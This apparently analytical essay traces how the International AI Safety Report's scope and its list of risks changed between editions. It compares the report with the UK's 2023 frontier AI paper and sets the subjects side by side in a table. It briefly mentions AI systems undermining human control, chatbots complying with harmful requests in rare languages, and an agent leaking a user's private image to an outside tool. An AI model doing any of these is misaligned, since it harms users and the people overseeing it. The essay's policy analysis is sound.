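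Bengio noted in 2025 that the same system may give medical advice, check computer code for vulnerabilities and generate photos, which makes it harder for developers to anticipate how people will use it, identify the risks and test how it will behave in each setting.

These remarks also suggest a reply to the objection. If one system can do all these things, its breadth is part of the danger, and a separate term for each use would hide that a single model underlies them all. The International AI Safety Report keeps the subject manageable by discussing risks one at a time, so a reader concerned with cyberattacks can go straight to the evidence on them.

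This defence of the term is good for a scientific review but weaker for a statute. A legislator who adopted the report's definition of "general-purpose AI" would still have to decide which models to regulate and for which uses.

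## The lists of risks: what changed while the term stayed the same

The 2025 report has 13 sections on particular risks and the 2026 report has eight, though both are about "general-purpose AI". Using the term therefore did not commit the writers to covering a broad range of risks, though it allowed them to.

### How breadth of use feeds each kind of risk

Every edition sorts risks into three categories. Malicious use means that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. Malfunctions are failures that cause unintended harm. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and some of them, such as job losses, can arise even if every system works as its developer hoped. The categories overlap, and Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that they do not cover everything.

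The breadth of general-purpose AI makes all three kinds of risk worse. It increases the risk of malicious use because the same skills can often be used for good or harm. A system that can write working software can also help to write malware, and one that can summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

Testing cannot rule out malfunctions in general-purpose AI, because developers cannot foresee every use. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that computer scientists could not guarantee that "System X will not do Y". He gave the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Some lawyers trusted that result enough to use the model in their practice, where it invented citations, and they faced severe professional consequences. The exam measured a real ability but did not test the model on legal work. Differences between languages create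 a similar problem. Some researchers found chatbots more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data.

Systemic risks can arise because banks, hospitals and armed forces may all rely on the same general-purpose model, so one flaw can affect many sectors. Software that only reads X-rays would fail only in the hospitals that use it. Bengio warned that several banks using one model might make similar choices at the same time and destabilise markets, and that an attack on a widely used AI service could disrupt public infrastructure that depends on it. Faults can also reach many people quickly, as ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch.

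Breadth also matters for jobs, because general-purpose AI can do some of the problem-solving and decision-making that used to need people, while earlier computers mostly took over routine tasks that programmers could reduce to rules. The interim report includes an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, by automating parts of the work or changing how people do it.

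None of this is a reason to call the subject "general-purpose AI" rather than "frontier AI". The UK Government had already made the argument about testing in its October 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. Officials wrote that nobody could exhaustively evaluate what people might do with such systems, and cited researchers who compared the underlying models to electricity because the models had so many uses.

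### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The name of the third category, "systemic risks", can mislead readers who know EU law. In a footnote to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses the term for risks from general-purpose AI models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The Act's definition, as they describe it, depends on how large the harm could be, while the report's category is for harm that comes from widespread use.

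Suppose that a person with little training in biology uses an advanced model to make a dangerous pathogen. This is a systemic risk in the EU's sense because the pathogen could kill many people. The report puts it under malicious use because one user with one model could cause the harm without widespread deployment. The report's chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy, while biological weapons are covered elsewhere.

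### The four lists

The table shows which subjects had their own section in the UK's paper on frontier AI and in the three editions of the report on general-purpose AI. Each row covers a subject rather than a section title, because the titles changed over time. "No" means that a subject had no section of its own, though it may still appear elsewhere in the document.

| Subject | UK paper on frontier AI (October 2023) | Interim report (May 2024) | 2025 report | 2026 report |
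|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable products | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
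| Unintended damage to the information environment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Global divide in AI research | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | No, but listed as a factor that worsens other risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **7** | **13** | **13** | **8** |

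The list nearly doubled when the subject changed from frontier AI to general-purpose AI, but the new term may not explain all of the growth. The UK Government said that its frontier AI paper highlighted only "some salient examples", so the earlier list was shorter partly because it aimed to cover less. The treatment of bias is better evidence of the term's effect. Officials gave bias a section in a paper about frontier AI, while the 2026 edition has no section on it despite being about general-purpose AI, so the choice of term did not settle whether bias was included.

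Some of the subjects added in 2024 would also have suited a report on frontier AI. Market concentration is a problem mainly because so few companies can afford to build the most advanced models. Energy use would fit too, since the largest models need the most electricity to train. The interim report estimated that the largest training runs of 2023 used around 40 gigawatt-hours each. If that figure tripled every year, a single run at the end of the decade would use about 90 terawatt-hours, more than half of what all US data centres consumed in 2022.

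Most of the sections that the 2026 report dropped from the 2025 version covered systemic risks. It kept all four sections on malicious use, and the only section on malfunctions it dropped was the one on bias. Of the six sections on systemic risks, it kept only the one on the labour market.

The International AI Safety Report added human autonomy to its list of risks. Bengio and colleagues use the term to mean people's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. They cite a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The section also covers "AI companions", which are apps that people use for emotional conversation. Some of these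 apps have tens of millions of users.

Even this new section has a precedent in the UK Government's 2023 paper on frontier AI, which discussed people's tendency to trust machines too much and their attachment to companion chatbots as possible routes to losing control of AI. The 2026 edition splits the subject of losing control between two sections. The section on loss of control concentrates on AI systems actively undermining human control, while the section on autonomy covers part of the slower process in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions.

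### Why the 2026 list is shorter

Bengio and colleagues concentrated on "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities, mainly because uncertainty is greatest there and because the UN's scientific panel was set to examine the wider effects of AI. They quoted the Bletchley Declaration's language about the "frontier" in support, but acknowledged that it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The declaration could therefore have justified the longer list of 2025 just as well.

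The argument from uncertainty explains only some of the cuts. In January 2025 Bengio described several harms as "already well established": scams, sexual imagery made without consent or depicting children, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations. The 2026 edition still has sections covering scams, sexual imagery and unreliability, but none on bias or privacy. If harms were cut because they were too settled to count as emerging, all five should have gone.

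One reply is that "emerging" refers to where a risk comes from, not whether it has happened yet. Bengio and colleagues say some emerging risks are already causing documented harm. Fake content fits this description because it becomes more dangerous as models improve. In one study, listeners mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. It is also uncertain how common fake content is, because most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents and victims are often reluctant to report. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them.

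This reply works less well for privacy, which was both uncertain and changing. Bengio's 2025 description of it sounds much like an emerging risk. He wrote that researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations from general-purpose AI, but that its growing use in healthcare and workplace monitoring was creating new risks.

The wish to complement other bodies explains the cuts better. Bias and privacy are among the broader concerns that the Declaration mentions, and a UN panel with a wide remit could reasonably take them on. This doesn't explain why the labour market stayed, since it is just as broad a social question. The writers may have kept it because its future depends heavily on what AI becomes able to do. They note that many of the disagreements among economists stem from different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people.

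The division of labour also left a gap, because the UN panel's preliminary report came five months after the narrower edition. Readers who wanted a wider assessment in February had to wait or go back to the 2025 report.

### Where the dropped subjects went

All six subjects that lost their sections still appear in the 2026 report, usually in discussions of other questions. Energy is the clearest case, because Bengio and colleagues now discuss it when considering whether a shortage of electricity will slow AI progress. They cite estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of US homes, but conclude that a shortage probably won't slow progress before the end of the decade. In 2024, growing energy use was listed under risks to the environment, together with carbon emissions and water consumption.

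Privacy and bias appear among the reliability problems. In one example, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. In another, a model gave "inaccurate and biased medical information", which the writers class as a hallucination. They also note that models perform worse in languages with little presence online. The interim report had treated the dominance of English in training data as a source of bias, but the later report treats the weaker performance as a limit on what the models can do.

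The report still touches on market concentration in two places. It warns that AI agents built on the same underlying model might fail in the same way, which is a smaller version of the earlier worry about banks. It also cites an estimate that a single company may hold between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips, but uses it to show that companies can keep training larger models. The section on jobs still covers part of the research divide, citing a study that suggests AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Copyright comes up in the description of how developers prepare training data, because careful selection can reduce violations.

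A reader can therefore still find facts about these subjects, but they are relevant to different questions. The interim report's section on bias examined race, gender, age and disability in turn, and then people who face several kinds of discrimination at once. The older editions are better for readers who want that kind of analysis.

### What the exclusion of narrow AI leaves out

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sets aside privacy and copyright, although both are risks of general-purpose AI. Narrow AI was outside the report's scope from the start, which excludes many systems that already affect people's lives, such as software trained only to sort job applications, programs that steer cars, and autonomous weapons.

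Bengio accepted that such systems can do serious harm. He also said that other forums cover these topics. That remark comes directly after his sentence about military uses, so it clearly applies to weapons but may not apply to hiring and car crashes.

The writers still used evidence about narrow AI when they needed it. Bengio said that the interim report's section on bias drew on research about both narrow and general-purpose AI. Its examples include racial bias in commercial facial recognition, poor predictions of whether defendants of colour would reoffend, and systems that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised groups. This was sensible, because research on bias is much older than ChatGPT. When bias lost its section in 2026, the report also lost a natural place for evidence about narrow AI.

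Bengio and colleagues still include an example from biology, an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. Such tools matter to a report on general-purpose AI because AI agents can now operate them for people who lack the expertise to use them. A hiring program that works on its own has no such connection to general-purpose AI, even if its decisions are unfair.

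### Objections to the scope

Critics could say that the 2026 list favours speculative dangers over harms that people already suffer. This complaint predates the report. In October 2023 the UK Government acknowledged that some experts thought attention to loss of control "distracts from present harms", and the civil society groups that criticised the Bletchley summit argued similarly. The complaint is stronger against the narrower 2026 list, which keeps a section on loss of control, a risk some experts consider implausible, but drops the section on bias, which Bengio had called well established a year earlier.

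Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control deserves attention because the outcome could be extremely severe and preparing for it may take a long time. They also caution that including a risk does not mean that it is likely or serious, or that governments must act on it. By the same logic, leaving a risk out does not mean that it is unimportant. Several of the eight sections also cover present harms, including fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks. These are fair answers, but they do not explain why bias in particular was dropped. The writers rely on other bodies' work on bias to justify that choice.

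A second objection concerns poorer countries. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 report that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The 2026 edition dropped the section on the research divide, in which unequal access to computing power was a central theme. Vaishnaw did not criticise the change, and he listed "concentration of power" among the subjects that the report reviews, although the section on market concentration had also been dropped. Still, his account of what safety means fits the 2025 list of risks better than the 2026 list.

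The 2025 list is open to the opposite objection, that it stretched "safety" too far. Copyright is the obvious example, since a dispute over who should pay for training data looks more like a commercial matter. Bengio connected it to safety by arguing that unclear law leads companies to reveal less about the data they use, which makes it harder for outside researchers to study the risks of their models. The 2026 report has no section on copyright, but Bengio and colleagues still list poor transparency about training data among the gaps in the evidence.
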